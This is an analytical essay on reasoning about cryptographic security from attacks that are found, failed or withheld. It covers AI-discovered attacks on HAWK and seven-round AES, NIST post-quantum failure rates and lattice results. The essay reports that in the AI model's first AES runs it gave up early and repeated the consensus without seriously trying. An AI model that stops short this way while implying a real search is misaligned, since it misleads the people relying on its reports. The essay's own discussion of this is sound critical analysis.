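Anthropic sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June but does not give the day, so they may have received a valid attack while other people were publicly refuting the flawed one, or shortly afterwards. In either case, by the end of June the public record contained a failed attack on a scheme whose designers had been told how to weaken it. This situation lasted at least four weeks and at most a little over eight.

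Delaying publication was normal practice, since it gives a system's designers time to check a result, and nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. The delay probably also explains how the team could withdraw so quickly. But outsiders who became more confident in HAWK after the June refutation didn't know about the most important attack. Their estimate of the probability that HAWK was weak should have allowed for the chance that someone had an attack and wasn't yet ready to publish it.

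By 27 July, public evidence already cast doubt on HAWK's security. The scheme was less than four years old, and its age alone implied a more than 20% chance that it would be broken within a year. It also had a known possible route of attack, and a valid attack had appeared ten days earlier. A careful outsider should have thought further damage fairly likely, and HAWK's designers should have been almost certain of it because they had been checking Anthropic's result.

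### Searches that stopped too early

Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK also suggests that an attempt can fail even when the attacker has considered the right approach. Several copies of the model worked on HAWK at once. According to Anthropic, two of them investigated the key idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other found a way to use it. If only the first copy had investigated the idea, the result would have been another failed attempt. The person supervising the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

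The search for attacks on AES was even less promising at first. AES encrypts data by repeating an operation in rounds, ten in the version Anthropic studied, and cryptanalysts practise on versions with fewer rounds. In its first runs, the model reported no progress and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. After a few more prompts like this, the model found an attack on seven of the ten rounds that was between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best.

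AES is still safe, because the attack doesn't work on all ten rounds and needs about $2^{105}$ chosen messages even for seven. But in the early runs, the model mostly repeated the general opinion that AES is secure instead of making a serious attempt to break it, so its failure added little evidence for that opinion. Including those runs in a list of failed attacks would have been very misleading, because anyone reading "a leading AI model attacked AES and found nothing" would assume that the model had seriously tried.

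The model discovered the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because people could run the whole program on the practice version. As models find more attacks than people can check, more suspected attacks will be missing from the public record, even if everyone intends to publish.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

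The Exponential Time Hypothesis went unrefuted for 27 years, from 1999 until October 2026. It is not a cryptosystem, but many experts knew it well because so many other hardness results depended on it. Far fewer were trying to refute it, and a theorist who builds on a hypothesis tests it only if the conclusions turn out to be absurd.

Even the day before the refutation, a careful observer could reasonably have been unsure of the hypothesis. Some years earlier, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams had published a personal estimate that it had about a 70% chance of being true. Researchers had also kept finding faster methods for solving logical formulas, though all of them still took exponential time. This progress was compatible with the hypothesis, which says only that the improvements must stop somewhere above a certain limit.

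OpenAI's model produced a method that counts all the solutions of a formula in less than exponential time. Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that Anthropic's model had independently reached the same result. OpenAI sent its proof to specialists including Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the exponential time hypothesis. Since two companies' models succeeded at almost the same time where people had failed for decades, the earlier failures were probably a poor guide to what the models would find. The models had much greater detection power for a problem within their reach.

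None of this made any formula easier to solve in practice. The threshold of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses that Szeider calculated is for the better version of the method, in an appendix to OpenAI's paper. The version in the main text uses exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables, a number with about three billion digits. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had verified by computer and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though its bound is weaker and still below exponential.

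Someone who was 70% sure of the hypothesis on 25 October should have become sure soon afterwards that it was false, without changing their predictions about how long real computers would take. The 27 years of failed attempts were good evidence about practical methods, but weaker evidence about whether there was a method that would become useful only at sizes nobody will ever reach.

### Weaknesses without names

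On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

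*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse had learned of it through classified channels, did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and saw no immediate threat. The centre kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should migrate by the end of 2030, but Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

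Outsiders tried to work out what had been found from the wording of the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) observed that it told operators to look for elliptic-curve systems other than two of the larger ones, but still allowed RSA and the larger curve P-384 as temporary measures. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. If so, the weakness was in an idea that cryptographers had first proposed 41 years earlier, in 1985. Judging by age alone, an idea that old would have had about a 2% chance of being broken within a year.

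Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubted that the list revealed so much. The NSA had recommended P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits since before the discoveries, so Hurst would have expected to see them on the list even if nobody had found a new attack. This is a good objection, because if the list would have looked the same either way, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it provides little evidence about which curves are weak. Valsorda also pointed out that the NSA now accepted a hybrid it had previously discouraged, which is better evidence of hurry than of a particular target.

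The advice about RSA may be more informative. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), took RSA's continued approval as a sign that the AI models had made no progress on factoring. An agency that knew of a new weakness in RSA would be unlikely to recommend it as a fallback for its own country's secrets, even temporarily. But the inference isn't certain, because removing RSA from the list would have shown every attacker where to look. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a private briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Prince may have been advising people on what to replace, since a large quantum computer would break both anyway.

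### What people could have known on 1 December

Before the NSA's notice on 2 December, several people had noticed that cryptography was absent from a list of 376 mathematical papers that OpenAI had released. Birch (2026) remarked on this on 22 October in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, treated the gap as some evidence that laboratories were withholding results, but gave a reason for doubt, which was that an attack needs a new idea, and proving a theorem that everyone already believes doesn't break any encryption. On 1 December, Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called the rumours about AI companies cracking encryption irresponsible.

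Recht had a point about the rumours. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that many of them seem to have come from a misreading of Scott Aaronson, who had said that laboratories were almost certainly sitting on "one or more bombshells". As Zvi understands it, "cracked" was also the wrong word for what the laboratories had found. Cook's argument is weaker, because the models did produce new ideas, as Anthropic had already shown with HAWK.

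Anthropic's July announcement was better evidence than any rumour. The company said that the HAWK and AES attacks were the strongest it had found so far, and asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. A reader who trusted Anthropic could conclude that it had no stronger unpublished attack at that point. By December the statement was four months old and the models were stronger. A careful observer should then have thought it quite possible that some laboratory had an unpublished attack on something important, but unlikely for any particular algorithm.

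### When finders may keep quiet

Public silence about a system is reassuring only if people who find an attack would publish it. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is breakable, $D$ the probability that a search by AI companies would find the attack if one exists, and $w$ the probability that they would withhold it. A secure system always produces silence. A breakable one produces silence with probability

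$$1 - D(1-w).$$

The public should therefore treat the search as if its detection power were $D(1-w)$. With $p = 10\%$ and $D = 50\%$, silence has these effects:

| Chance that a finder would withhold | Probability that the system is breakable | Probability that someone is withholding an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% |

Silence nearly halves the doubt if finders always publish, but has no effect if they always withhold, however good the search was. These numbers are only illustrative, but finders do differ in how likely they are to publish. University cryptanalysts gain a great deal from publishing a break, so $w$ is low for them. A company that finds an attack on the encryption its own customers use has strong reasons to tell a government first and everyone else much later. An AI company's silence is therefore weaker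 evidence of safety when the attack would be more dangerous.

Selective silence can even increase doubt. Suppose that a laboratory with nothing to hide has a 40% chance of including some minor cryptography in a large release of results, and one with a dangerous attack has only a 10% chance, because it is withholding everything in that area. With the same $p$ and $D$, a release without any cryptography raises the probability that the system is breakable from 10% to about 12%. This argument from the missing papers is valid but weak, because there are many harmless reasons for a gap in a list.

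Experts withheld knowledge of attacks long before AI. By 1974, the IBM researchers designing DES, the American encryption standard of that period, knew of a powerful class of attacks now called differential cryptanalysis. They designed DES to resist it and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. For some sixteen years, other designers could have concluded from the lack of published attacks that their ciphers were safe against everything the experts knew, but some of those ciphers turned out to be weak against differential cryptanalysis.

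An explicit statement that a system is unaffected is stronger evidence than silence, because a company that had an attack would have to lie to make it. Valsorda argued that Anthropic's published lattice result should increase confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, since the laboratories are evidently studying them and this is the best result they have found. Taken alone, that reasoning fails if the laboratories publish only their harmless results. It became much stronger when the two companies stated that their findings did not affect the new standards and hurried to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They would have little reason to make that move if they had a serious attack on ML-KEM. They could still find one later and say nothing for a while.

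Failures by other people may also become less informative. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards may well prevent harm, but an outside researcher who asks a commercial model to attack a cipher and gets nothing useful will learn very little about the cipher.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could remove doubt about whether a claimed attack is real without showing how the attack works, because it convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* (Bischoff) describes researchers using such proofs after Google kept a quantum computing result secret to prevent misuse, although the secrecy backfired. These proofs don't help with attacks that a company chooses not to mention.

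A company could publish a dated statement that it has found no serious problems, as Anthropic did in July, and renew it regularly. If it later found a serious problem, it would have to lie or let the statement lapse. If the statement covered a single algorithm, the lapse would show attackers where to look. A statement covering many algorithms would reveal less, but it would also be less useful to anyone who needs to know whether a particular one is still safe.

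## How often reviewed cryptosystems fail, and how attention is measured

To measure how often reviewed systems fail, as SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK did, a researcher has to take a whole group of systems as it stood on some date and find out what happened to each. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, did this for the 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in December 2017, at the start of its post-quantum project. Researchers who can choose among many groups may pick the one with the most striking result, even unintentionally. Bernstein reduced this risk by using a famous group and comparing only selections that other people had already made from it.

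### The failure rates of 69 submissions

The study compares all 69 submissions with two smaller groups. One is the 48 that nobody had publicly broken by the end of the first round of review, in January 2019. The other is the 28 of those 48 that NIST then selected for its second round. (NIST announced 26 candidates, but some were mergers, and Bernstein counted the original submissions and left out two candidates that were new designs.)

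A submission failed if someone had published an attack on its smallest proposed size that needed less computation than finding an AES-128 key, which was NIST's minimum. Doubtful cases counted as unbroken. Software bugs didn't count, and neither did attacks that worked only on later versions. By 1 November 2023 the results were:

| Group | Submissions | Failures | Failure rate | Chance of at least this many failures if the true rate were 10% |
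|---|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% | about 1 in 700 trillion |
| Unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% | about 1 in 450 |
| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% | about 1 in 4,000 |

The last column shows Bernstein's test of three optimistic hypotheses, that at least 90% of the systems in each group would be secure. All three did badly. The exact definition of failure matters little for the top row, because 20 of the 33 attacks were fast enough to run and only one of the other 13 was close to NIST's minimum. Bernstein repeatedly warns that these are only the known failures and that the true rates could be much higher.

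The middle row is the most useful for deciding whether to trust a new system. A design that had survived a year of public review had a one in four chance of failing within the next five years.

The bottom row is more surprising, since NIST had said that security was its most important criterion. NIST kept 10 of the 12 submissions that later failed, but only 18 of the 36 that didn't. Bernstein compared this with choosing 28 of the 48 at random. Whatever the underlying failure rate, a random choice would have less than a 0.75% chance of including at least 10 failures when there were at most 12 in total. Bernstein concluded with more than 99% confidence that the difference was not due to chance.

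That is probably too strong, because the test leaves out equally lopsided results with a larger total, such as 11 failures out of 13. In a more common test, which takes the 12 failures as given, a random choice of 28 would include at least 10 of them 4.2% of the time.

The failures also weren't independent, as Bernstein acknowledges. One improved attack accounted for four of NIST's ten failures, all in submissions that used the same kind of error-correcting code, and another accounted for two closely related submissions that had merged. If we count each of these sets as one system, there are 8 failures among 44 systems, and a random choice would do as badly as NIST's about 19% of the time. If we count only attacks fast enough to run, the failure rates hardly differ, at 4 in 28 for the selected submissions and 2 in 20 for the rejected ones.

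So the study provides no evidence that official selection lowered the risk, and only weak evidence that selection raised it. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast systems and that fast systems may be less secure. Alternatively, NIST's choice may have attracted cryptanalysts to the selected systems, leaving flaws in the rejected ones undiscovered. If attackers broke six more of the rejected submissions and none of the selected ones, the failure rate for all 48 would rise to 37.5%, and NIST's selection would look slightly better than average.

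### The first year and the years since

Attacks came quickly at first. In *Crypto horror stories*, Bernstein and Lange count 8 of the 69 submissions as attacked by the end of 2017, ten days after NIST posted them. The count rose to 22 by the end of 2018 and 30 by the end of 2019. Some of these attacks didn't break a system but showed that it was less secure than its designers had claimed. In their December 2018 talk, *The year in post-quantum crypto*, Lange and Bernstein said that 13 of the 22 were completely broken, meaning that attacks defeated every size the designers had proposed.

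Under the 2023 study's stricter definition, 21 of the 69 submissions (30%) failed in the first round. Bernstein had earlier estimated that about a third of the 15 submissions to the AES competition, held two decades before, failed within a year. The two competitions asked for very different kinds of system but had similar failure rates, so a first-year failure rate of about a third may be fairly typical.

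The rate then fell sharply to about 6% a year, with 12 of 48 systems lost in almost five years. The formula based on age alone would have given a system that had lasted 13 months a 19% chance of lasting until November 2023, but 75% of the 48 did. Some of the designs were much older than the competition, which explains part of the difference. Even so, the formula seems too pessimistic about systems that have survived their first year of serious attacks.

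Bernstein's tally stops in November 2023, so 33 is a minimum for 2026. Attacks on lattices have continued to improve. In October 2025 Bernstein (2025) pointed to a paper that had reduced lattice security by a few bits in experiments, and perhaps by about ten bits at the sizes people use. Each lost bit halves the attacker's computation, so losing ten would make an attack about a thousand times faster. But the uncertainty about Kyber's security is larger than that. Its designers estimated that attacking their smallest version would take between $2^{135}$ and $2^{165}$ operations. NIST's minimum of $2^{143}$ falls within that range, so Kyber would still count as unbroken under Bernstein's rules. Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 wouldn't add a failure either, because it is far slower than older attacks at these sizes.

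A big enough advance in attacks on lattices could quickly raise the failure rate. Twelve of the 28 submissions that NIST selected are based on lattices, and none of the twelve had failed by 2023. If all twelve failed, the rate for NIST's selection would rise from 36% to 79%.

### Why the rates don't apply to factoring

These rates are a reasonable starting point for a new design that has had a year of public review, but a poor one for an old assumption such as the hardness of factoring, which survived its early years of scrutiny decades ago.

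Many of the 69 also failed because of details of the new scheme, while the older problem behind it remained hard. RaCoSS was based on error-correcting codes, which cryptographers consider a respectable foundation, but attackers broke it in three different ways. Attackers broke BIG QUAKE and Round2 by exploiting how they used hash functions, and the attacks took about as long as ordinary decryption. Failures like these are very weak evidence about whether factoring is hard.

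Two of the 69 submissions did depend on factoring. They used RSA with keys of gigabytes or even terabytes, so that breaking them would be too much work even for a quantum computer. NIST rejected both as too inefficient. Neither has failed, but a sample of two is too small to support much of a conclusion.

A better comparison group for factoring would be every problem that cryptographers had relied on for at least twenty years. The list would be short, and its members would tend to fail together. For example, Shor's algorithm threatens both factoring and elliptic curves.

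Designers' confidence in their own work is weak evidence that it is secure. The 260 people behind the 69 submissions to NIST presumably believed that their systems were secure, but about half of the systems weren't. An expert who says that factoring is hard has much better evidence, but that evidence comes from the history of factoring, and the expert's confidence adds little to it.

### What "much studied" can mean

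Cryptographers often defend an assumption by saying that people have studied it for a long time. Bernstein and Lange quote a 2006 statement that mathematicians had studied lattice problems intensively for more than a century, and a 2017 statement that traced this work back to Gauss. They then list improvements in the best attacks. The fastest methods for finding the shortest vector in an $N$-dimensional lattice take about $2^{cN}$ steps, and between 2008 and 2015 researchers reduced $c$ from 0.415 to 0.292. In 400 dimensions, ignoring smaller terms, this makes the attack faster by a factor of about $2^{49}$, or more than 500 trillion.

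Seven years of work by people who wanted to break cryptosystems, or at least to know how hard that would be, achieved something that the previous century had not. Earlier mathematicians such as Gauss had no reason to look for short vectors in 400 dimensions. The number of years since publication is therefore a good measure of attention only if people spent those years on attacks.

Counting papers has a similar problem, since most papers on a cryptosystem may be about making it faster or building on it. Counting specialists is better, but the count has to be compared with the amount of work they face. The 69 submission documents ran to more than a million words, which Lange and Bernstein considered harder to review than a million lines of code. Attendance at the main post-quantum conference grew from about 40 in 2006 to 350 in 2018, but there were still too few people to examine everything.

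Cryptanalysts therefore had to choose which submissions to attack. The two speakers joked that starting with the specifications written in Microsoft Word was a good strategy, and that it had worked. The submissions from a European research project that Lange led had held up well, but the speakers raised the more serious possibility that attackers had left them alone because they expected experienced designers to be difficult targets. If so, the lack of attacks improved a reputation that had itself kept attackers away.

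Even a small change to a scheme can make part of its record irrelevant, so it also matters whether people studied the exact scheme or only its relatives. During the first round, the teams behind HILA5 and Round2 merged their designs into one called Round5 and described it as a leading candidate for security. Three weeks later, Mike Hamburg found strong reasons to think it would fail to decrypt messages much more often than the team had claimed. Attackers can use such failures to learn secret information. Neither original design contained the mistake, so a year of work on them could not have found it.

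Attackers may also concentrate on one kind of attack. NIST's project was meant to find systems that could resist quantum computers, but none of the 33 failures came from a quantum attack. Bernstein thinks the rules may be partly responsible. An attack counted as a break if it needed fewer than about $2^{128}$ ordinary operations or $2^{64}$ quantum ones, and for almost all the submissions the known attacks were closer to the first target. In one paper, Martin Albrecht and three colleagues estimated that quantum versions of their new lattice algorithms would beat the earlier quantum attacks at sizes of practical interest, but stressed that this did not affect any submission's claimed security level. Years passed before anyone published a concrete analysis of the resources such an attack would need.

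This supports Adi Shamir's view that quantum attacks on lattices were still largely unexplored. Most of the work on lattices since 2017 did not study quantum attacks, so it should not be counted as evidence against them.

Ideally, people would measure how many hours competent attackers spent on the exact scheme, broken down by type of attack, and the chance of finding a flaw in that time. Nobody keeps such records. Bernstein recommends studying how cryptanalysts divide their time and how the time they spend on a system affects the chance that they miss an attack.

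### Challenges that could refute an assumption

A public challenge makes some of this attention visible. From 1991 to 2007, RSA Laboratories offered cash prizes for factoring numbers on a published list, so anyone could see how large a number people could factor. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small prize attracts few specialists and someone who could factor real keys might make more money in other ways.

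Some assumptions don't allow a good challenge. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) proposes classifying assumptions by how hard it would be to publicly show they were false, if they were. The assumption that factoring is hard belongs in the best class. A referee multiplies two large random primes and publishes the product. Anyone who sends back the primes has proved that they can factor numbers of that size, and the referee can check the answer with one multiplication.

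In the next class, checking takes longer as the attacker's advantage gets smaller. Suppose the assumption is that nobody can distinguish encrypted data from random data, and an attacker claims to guess correctly 50.1% of the time. The referee would need roughly a million trials to be confident that this wasn't luck. In the weakest class, the referee may have to run the attacker's whole program, which is impossible if the attack takes $2^{100}$ steps. Some assumptions don't even reach this class, such as the assumption that anybody who can produce a certain pair of numbers must also know a secret that connects them. To refute it, someone would have to show that a working program does not "know" the secret.

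AES is a block cipher, and Naor's most prominent open problem was to design an efficient block cipher with a good challenge. An attack on a block cipher may depend on choosing messages and seeing how they are encrypted, and no fixed challenge can cover every choice. Anthropic's attack on seven rounds of AES needs far too many chosen messages for anyone to win a contest with it.

The ranking helps to decide how much a lack of successful attacks should count. If an assumption is in the best class, an unknown student could refute it by email, without revealing the method or persuading an expert to read a proof. Failure to refute it is then evidence for the assumption, at least at the sizes in the challenge. If experts must spend a month checking each claimed attack, some correct attacks may never be checked.

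Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai took up Naor's idea in 2015. They worried that cryptographers kept introducing new assumptions that were complicated to define, difficult to interpret and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that used them. In the extreme case, a designer assumes that a scheme is secure and then proves it secure from that assumption, so the proof is correct but adds nothing. They argued that cryptographers should rely on assumptions independent of the schemes built on them.

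Independence matters for attention because people attack an assumption that many schemes share even if they have never heard of any particular scheme. An assumption made to fit one scheme gets only the attention that scheme attracts, even if it resembles a famous problem, as SIKE's did. But an independent assumption can still be false, and requiring independence would rule out some useful systems that nobody knows how to build from standard assumptions.

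### Hours of search and years of review

AI makes all these measures harder to use. Models may be much better than people at some classes of attack and worse at others, so there is probably no fixed way to convert a model's search time into expert review time. The HAWK result doesn't show that 60 hours of a model's search are worth more than two years of expert review, because the same model spent about a week on AES without threatening the full cipher.

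The pace of attacks also affects how much confidence a system's age justifies. The age formula gives a ten-year-old system a 91% chance of lasting another year. Suppose that AI models do as much searching in that year as people did in the previous ten. If we apply the formula to the amount of searching instead of the number of years, the chance falls to 50%. The formula is always too pessimistic about a sound system, but the drop shows why someone in 2026 shouldn't simply extend a survival rate from before AI models could do serious cryptanalysis.

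China's competition for new cryptographic standards (NGCC) may be an early example of the faster pace. Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, reports 104 public findings about the candidates within three days in September 2026. An AI-assisted sweep found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second. The 104 findings are not comparable with Bernstein's 33 failures, which exclude code bugs. Five broken designs in two days is fast but not unprecedented, since eight of NIST's 69 submissions were successfully attacked within ten days in 2017, without modern AI.

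It would be better to estimate each search's chance of finding an existing flaw than to convert hours into years. Suppose a system has survived a year of public review and, following Bernstein's middle row, has a 25% chance of being breakable. A model then attacks it and fails. If the search had a 5% chance of finding an existing flaw, the chance that the system is breakable falls only to 24%. With a 50% chance of detection, it falls to 14%, and with a 90% chance, to 3%. If a company announces only that its model found nothing, readers can't tell which of these figures applies.

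Someone could estimate the model's detection power by running it on the 33 submissions that failed and counting how many it breaks, but the attacks on them have been public for years and are very likely in its training data. Systems that failed after the model's training cutoff would be a fairer test, but there are fewer of them.

In a statement on 30 November 2026, CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, what resisted and how much effort each took. Anthropic had reported no improvement in ordinary attacks on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on the unstructured ones. In the same statement, CIRG counted this, together with some new theorems, as "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured systems are secure. That seems right, but the statement doesn't include how hard Anthropic had looked, which readers need to know to judge how meaningful the evidence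 is.

Companies could start by reporting the hours and cost of each attack. Readers would also need to know whether the model worked on the problem throughout or stopped early, as it did in its first runs on AES. Companies could also name their targets before they start. Otherwise, a company might attack fifty systems and report only the most newsworthy results. To avoid the same bias, Bernstein used a group that NIST had already defined.

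### Goldwasser's case for trust through scrutiny

Four days after CIRG's statement, Goldwasser argued in Fortune that people should welcome discoveries like Anthropic's. She wrote that confidence in cryptography should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries, not from an absence of attacks. She wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate on disclosing dangerous results, but opposes slowing the research because adversaries would continue theirs. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. The main homomorphic schemes are based on lattices.

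Bernstein has interests too, as a designer of several of the 69 submissions and a longstanding critic of NIST who has sued to obtain its documents. But his figures are easy to check, and they support part of Goldwasser's case. Public scrutiny removed 21 weak systems in about a year, before anyone standardised them. Schneier on Security's *NIST’s Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2022) compares such competitions to demolition derbies, in which everybody spends a few years attacking everybody else's designs, and calls this a good process. On that view, a competition should produce a high failure rate.

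The failures after the first round are harder to reconcile with this. A quarter of the 48 remaining systems failed even though they had already withstood scrutiny. NIST's experts then examined the 48 and did no better than chance at avoiding the weak ones. Scrutiny does work, since the failure rate fell from 30% in the first year to about 6% a year, but that is still far too high for a system that has to protect secrets for decades.

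The four systems that NIST chose to standardise in July 2022 have done better, with no known failures by the end of Bernstein's tally. But four systems are too few to prove much. Even if they were independent, a 53% failure rate would still produce no failures one time in twenty, and they are not fully independent, since three are based on lattices.

Goldwasser also recommends choosing sizes large enough to withstand future improvements in attacks. Larger sizes would have prevented some of the failures in Bernstein's count, which covers only the smallest size of each system. They wouldn't have helped SIKE, because researchers eventually recovered a secret key for its largest size in 11 seconds.

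## An attack that works only in theory: the lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems much faster than any earlier method when the problems are large enough, but it is far slower than known attacks at the sizes people use. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the result had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Within a week, NIST and many cryptographers had also said whether the attack had changed their minds.

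Otto reports that some specialists and the US government had received drafts on 16 November. The attack had therefore already lasted longer under expert review than Chen's attack or Simon's, which others refuted in eight and nine days respectively. Most of the disagreement since has been about how much a sound but impractical attack should affect confidence in a system's safety.

### Why the attack is slower at the sizes in use

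ML-KEM's table of multipliers consists of square blocks, and in each block the first row determines the others. Cryptographers call the width of a block the degree, $n$, and the number of blocks along each side the rank, $k$. All three sizes of ML-KEM have degree 256, with ranks of 2, 3 and 4. According to CIRG, the new algorithm needs roughly

$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

steps, where $\text{poly}(k)$ is a polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this growth is quasi-polynomial, which means faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far slower than exponential.

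The formula leaves out constants, so it doesn't give the number of operations needed at any particular size. CIRG estimated that separately, after using AI models to help optimise the attack. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a trillion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about $2^{364}$. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes an MIT cryptographer as saying that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", though they would have to be far larger than that.

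A simplified model shows how an algorithm can be this slow and still be a major advance. Suppose the new attack needs $2^{c(\log_2 n)^2}$ operations at degree $n$, where $c$ accounts for the rank and everything else the formula leaves out. At degree 256, $(\log_2 n)^2$ is 64, so an operation count above $2^{1000}$ means that $c$ is at least about 16. Suppose also that the older attacks need $2^{n/2}$ operations, which at degree 256 is a little below the designers' estimates for the smallest ML-KEM.

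| Degree | Older attacks | New attack, with $c = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{1024}$ |
| 1,024 | $2^{512}$ | $2^{1600}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{2048}$ | $2^{2304}$ |
| 8,192 | $2^{4096}$ | $2^{2704}$ |
| 65,536 | $2^{32768}$ | $2^{4096}$ |

The new attack becomes the faster one at a degree of about 4,800, where both need around $2^{2400}$ operations.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping the degree at 256, as CIRG points out, so they don't grow in the way the table assumes. FN-DSA, a lattice signature scheme that NIST also chose, gets stronger by doubling its degree from 512 to 1,024. That roughly doubles the exponent for older attacks, but in this model it raises the new attack's exponent by only 23%. FN-DSA's designers therefore have more reason to care about the result. However, Ryan, who assessed the papers for the security company Trail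 of Bits, considers all three degrees much too small for the attack to matter.

Making the attack practical would take an unusually large improvement. A version that ran a million times faster would reduce $2^{1024}$ operations only to about $2^{1004}$. To match the older attacks at degree 256, $c$ would have to fall from 16 to 2. Exponents do change, especially soon after a discovery, as one did in the better version of OpenAI's method for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. CIRG expects researchers to improve Anthropic's attack soon, but doesn't predict whether this will reduce the computation needed to break any real system.

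### Less confidence in structured lattices

Anthropic was right to lower its confidence in structured lattices. Cryptographers had long worried that the extra regularity might help an attacker, and there is now a quantum attack that uses it. How far confidence should fall depends on how often a theoretical attack like this one precedes a practical one.

Suppose someone thought on 29 November that a practical quantum attack on ML-KEM had a 5% chance of existing. If a theoretical attack is five times as likely to be found when a practical one exists, their estimate should rise to 21%. If it is only 1.5 times as likely, the estimate should rise to 7%. SIKE supports the higher ratio, since its break followed years of partial attacks that didn't threaten the proposed sizes. Matrix multiplication supports the lower one, since for decades the methods that are fastest in theory have been too slow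 to use on any matrix that fits in a computer.

In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". This is compatible with Anthropic's position, because the standards specify particular sizes, and the estimated computation needed to break them at those sizes has not changed. But NIST also said the field urgently needs to re-evaluate its projections now that AI provides more capable analytic tools.

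Scott Aaronson was much more pessimistic at first. He wrote *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) before the papers were out, when little more than the title of the main one was public. He said that the two structured problems behind ML-KEM and its relatives "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". The constants were apparently terrible, but he noted that constants "can be and very often are improved". He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, and recalled asking why designers had preferred to "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys.

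After the papers appeared, Aaronson added an update, which Tsai quotes. Its most important new information was that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank. The revision was sensible because an attack that was quasi-polynomial in both degree and rank would have threatened schemes that grow by adding blocks much more directly.

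Bernstein had raised a more general objection in June, on the cr.yp.to blog (2026). Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data is vulnerable to a polynomial-time quantum attack if it is built with the same kind of structure as ML-KEM. Claims about the security of structured lattices have since narrowed, and Bernstein called a claim limited to ranks of at least 2 "yet another narrowing". Anthropic's attack now covers small ranks above 1, so the claim must narrow again. If people restate a claim after every attack to exclude whatever has just failed, the survival of the latest version is weak evidence of security. But ML-KEM never used a rank of 1, and neither attack has reduced the estimated amount of computation needed to break it.

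Other cryptographers' reactions varied mainly in emphasis. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the compatible view of Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT that the work won't threaten today's encryption.

### More confidence in unstructured lattices

Anthropic trusted unstructured lattices more because of the theorems in its other three papers and because it had searched for better quantum attacks on the mainstream unstructured systems and found none. CIRG also accepted these reasons.

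The theorems are the more reliable part because other people can check them, and their value doesn't depend on how much effort went into them. But theorems of this kind normally connect the difficulty of one problem to that of another, as Regev's did, so they cannot rule out a fast attack on the underlying problem.

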